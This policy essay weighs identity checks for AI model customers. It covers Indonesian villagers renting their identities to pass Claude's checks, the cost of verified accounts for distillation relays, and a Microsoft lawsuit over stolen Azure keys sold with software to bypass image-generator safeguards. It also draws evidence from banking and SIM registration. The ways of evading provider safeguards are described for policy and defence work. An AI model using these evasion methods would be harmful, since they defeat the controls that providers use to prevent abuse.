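Nobody has published the share of AI customers who give up at an identity check. In a 2022 survey by Signicat, 68% of European consumers said they had abandoned an application for a financial product in the past year. That figure is a poor guide to a single sign-up page because it counts anyone who gave up even once, for any reason, including a long form. Signicat also sells identity checks and a product that it says reduces abandonment. A reseller could get a better estimate by introducing the check for a random half of new customers and comparing how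 many in each half are still buying three months later.

A check at sign-up doesn't slow down an automated system's later requests, and even PayPal's gateway, which confirms who is behind each request, adds only a few milliseconds. A provider disrupts these systems when it demands a new check from an account already in use, because a person has to complete it. If an insurer's software sorts 200 claims an hour and the provider suspends the account at 10 p.m., 2,000 claims will be waiting when an employee arrives to complete the check at 8 a.m.

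A grace period would avoid most of this. Commerce's draft would let a cloud company decide how customers may use an account while it tries to verify them, for instance by limiting their permissions or monitoring them more closely. A model provider could likewise keep answering the insurer's ordinary requests for a few days but block anything that touches on weapons or hacking. Giving a grace period to an account that appears to be collecting answers for a rival would be unwise, because the rival may be able to collect all it needs in a few days.

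### Renting an identity in Indonesia

In November 2026 several outlets described a trade in Claude accounts registered to Indonesian villagers, and Antipov relays two of their reports. The Indonesian news site Tirto.id described a viral post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, whose author claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 km from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers cash to pass the identity check in person. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, found advertisements for accounts in Indonesians' names at 350 to 2,400 yuan, depending on the subscription. The sellers did not promise that Anthropic would leave the accounts open.

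Nobody has confirmed the sales linked to the viral post, and Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis dan Jasa KYC Claude* (2026), an article on an Indonesian blog, notes that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed the story. The article also recounts an older story from social media, in which a share-trading app offered new users free shares worth 100,000 rupiah (about $6). People reportedly went to poor villages, registered the residents, sold the shares and paid the villagers in rice.

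The trade is plausible even if the motorcycle journey never happened. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes agents recruiting people in Africa and Latin America to pass identity checks, an account based partly on informal conversations. Qian also points to an earlier market in iris scans for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that gave each verified person one account. Dealers collected scans in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and these sold for under $30.

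People who sell their faces for identity checks take a risk they may not understand. A recruiter who has a villager's identity card and selfie can reuse them to open a bank account or take out a loan, and the police may contact the villager instead of the recruiter. Qian counts this among the harms of identity checks that few safety plans consider.

### What 20,000 identities would cost

The largest relay network that Anthropic has described ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. At the advertised prices, 20,000 verified accounts would cost between 7 million and 48 million yuan, or roughly $1 million to $7 million at seven yuan to the dollar.

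The answers themselves could cost less than that. Three Chinese laboratories collected 16 million answers. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the total of 32 billion tokens would have cost $800,000 at $25 per million, the list price of Anthropic's Opus models in early 2026, plus a charge for the prompts. Having to buy verified accounts would therefore have more than doubled the cost of the campaign.

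A well-funded laboratory could still afford the 48 million yuan. That is about 1% of the roughly $620 million that MiniMax, which collected most of the answers, raised when it went public in January 2026. Paying experts to write the 16 million answers instead would cost $80 million at $5 each, an invented price that is probably low for difficult programming work.

The estimate of 7 million to 48 million yuan could be too high or too low. Anthropic checks only some accounts, so if it asked one in ten for a passport, the network would need 2,000 straw account holders and pay a tenth as much. The advertised prices also probably include a subscription, which a distiller would have to buy anyway. But banned accounts need replacing, and recruiting 20,000 people takes time. A recruiter who signed up 20 villagers a day would need 1,000 working days, and a team of 20 would need 50. Such a team would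 be hard to hide from local police and journalists.

How quickly the provider closes bad accounts matters as much as the price of an account. According to Qian, relays often charge 1 yuan for access that costs $1 at the official price. A relay that paid 2,400 yuan for an account would have to resell $2,400 worth of access to recover that cost. If Anthropic closed the account after $500 worth, the relay would lose money unless it made up the difference by selling its customers' prompts and Claude's answers. Qian reports that some Chinese developers believe relays make their profit this way, but found no proof that relays do it systematically.

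Identity checks and monitoring therefore work better together, because a relay can replace a banned account almost for free if there is no check, and pays for each identity only once if there is no monitoring. Qian argues that restrictions on access rarely stop determined users and instead create a profitable business for anyone who can get round them. That fairly describes the Chinese market so far, but the size of the cost still matters. A laboratory may pay $50 or $340 for an account without hesitation, while a student who wants homework help will probably use a different model.

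### Stolen accounts

Thieves can avoid identity checks by using an account whose owner has already passed them. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using API keys stolen from its customers, including several American companies, to reach OpenAI's image generator on Azure. The group sold this access, along with software for bypassing the safeguards, to people who made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. Stricter identity checks on the companies that owned the keys would not have prevented this, because those companies had not misrepresented who they were.

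Stolen access can also be expensive for the victim. In 2024 the security company Sysdig calculated that a thief with a customer's cloud credentials could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges for AI models. Spending limits, alerts about unusual traffic and keys that expire quickly would all reduce the damage without identity checks.

Stricter checks could make theft more attractive. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes a warning from the presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security that the "identity-fraud market would expand" to supply attackers with accounts that look legitimate. The coalition adds that money spent on collecting documents cannot be spent on detecting abuse. This objection is serious for a small company whose only security engineer might spend a year building the identity system instead of watching for stolen keys.

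The lawsuit also shows that a company can sometimes identify offenders without checking them first. Microsoft got a court order to seize a website that the group relied on, and in February 2025 it named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. But this took months of investigation and a team of lawyers, which most companies would not devote to an ordinary case of abuse.

### Models that need no account

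People can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without identifying themselves to anyone. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so KYC on closed models can only keep barred users from abilities that open models don't yet have.

How much a customer loses by switching to an open model depends on what they want to do. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that wants to summarise invoices would lose very little. A laboratory that wants to copy Claude cannot switch, because it wants the abilities that open models lack. For someone planning a cyberattack, the newest closed model might find a flaw that an open one misses, and having to wait several months for a comparable open model would give software companies time to find and fix the flaw first.

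Running a large open model also takes money and skill. Even at four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, so the model needs several data-centre chips. Most people would rent those chips or pay a company to run the model for them, and either option means opening an account. But they can choose among many companies in many countries, and will presumably avoid those that ask for a passport.

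### Evidence from banks and phone companies

Nobody has yet measured whether identity checks reduce the abuse of AI models. Governments have required such checks in other industries for decades, and researchers have studied some of the results.

The evidence most relevant to resellers comes from firms that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should establish who their clients are. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up an untraceable company. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Telling the firms about the rules did not make them more careful. When the supposed client offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the firms asked for certified documents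 much less often.

The researchers never completed a purchase, so some of the firms might have asked for documents later. The emails also date from 2011 and 2012, and many countries have tightened their rules since. The experiment is still strong evidence that intermediaries required to check their customers may not do so when nobody is monitoring them, particularly if a customer pays well. A provider that relies on its resellers' checks could run the same test by sending them invented customers.

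Another question is whether the checks reduce crime when banks do carry them out. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Pol (2020) estimated that the rules deprive criminals of less than 0.1% of their money, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. These figures are weak evidence about prevention. Nobody knows how much money criminals make, and the amount recovered does not reflect crimes that people abandoned because they couldn't use a bank.

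*Drug Money and Bank Lending*, a study of Colombia by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. After the country tightened its rules in 2008, deposits in towns with a lot of drug trafficking fell relative to those in other towns, which suggests that the rules pushed some drug money out of the banks. The study does not show that traffickers sold fewer drugs, but it does show that the rules hurt bystanders. The banks that lost deposits lent less, and small firms that borrowed from them cut investment and jobs.

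Mandatory registration of SIM cards has weaker support. A 2016 review by the GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, found no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. The GSMA's members have to pay for registration, so it had a reason to be sceptical. Mexico required registration in 2009 and repealed the law three years later. Supporters of the repeal pointed out that extortion calls had risen by 40% and kidnappings by 8% while it was in force. But violence was rising in Mexico anyway, and there was no similar country without registration to compare it with, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the law failed or had too small an effect to notice.

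Registration also works badly if nobody checks the documents. The Philippines made SIM registration compulsory in late 2022. The following year, the country's National Bureau of Investigation told senators that it had registered SIM cards with an ID card showing a monkey's face.

Google's experience with phone numbers is probably the closest parallel to the trade in Claude accounts. Google asks some new users to confirm a phone number, which makes it more expensive to create accounts in bulk. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 verified Google accounts on the black market over ten months and examined 300,000 that Google had closed for abuse. Prices fell by 30% to 40% while sellers used free internet phone numbers and numbers from India and Indonesia. The researchers suspected that the Indian and Indonesian numbers belonged to people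 paid to pass the check. The fall in prices lasted until Google began to penalise numbers from the carriers that sellers abused most.

The study tracked prices but did not test what would have happened without Google's change, so something else may also have affected them. Still, it suggests that a provider can influence the price of a fraudulent account if it keeps finding out how sellers get past the check. Anthropic could do this by buying some of the advertised Indonesian accounts to see which of its checks they had passed.

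### What identity checks do well

The best argument for KYC is that many offenders are easily put off. A man who wants to poison a neighbour may well ask a chatbot about it from an account in his own name, and a request for his passport might make him think again. If he carries on, the police have his name and a record of what he asked. The US Commerce Department listed helping with law-enforcement requests as one purpose of its 2024 proposal.

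However, careless people often leave such evidence even without an identity check. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police, who already knew who he was, found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. A verified name helps most when investigators start with only a suspicious prompt and a throwaway email address.

How much a check achieves therefore depends on what the provider wants from it:

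| Aim | Value of an identity check | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deter or trace careless offenders | High | They use their own names, and the record can serve as evidence |
| Keep a banned person from returning | High if each person may have only one account | A new account needs another person's identity |
| Make relays and distillation more expensive | Moderate | Each account costs more, but only fast bans make the operator keep paying |
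| Exclude companies with barred owners | Low | A passport doesn't show who owns the employer |
| Stop a well-funded or skilled attacker | Low | The attacker can hire straw account holders or steal an account |
| Prevent the misuse of stolen accounts | None | The real owner has already passed |

The ratings in the table apply to checks of a document and a selfie. Evidence of a customer's purpose is harder to buy. A villager in Sumatra can present a genuine identity card, but probably not a contract in which a bank hires her to test its defences. If 250 of the reseller's 5,000 customers wanted a model with fewer restrictions on security work, a two-hour review of each would cost $59,000 at Commerce's wage. That is less than a third of the cost of spending 20 minutes on every customer.
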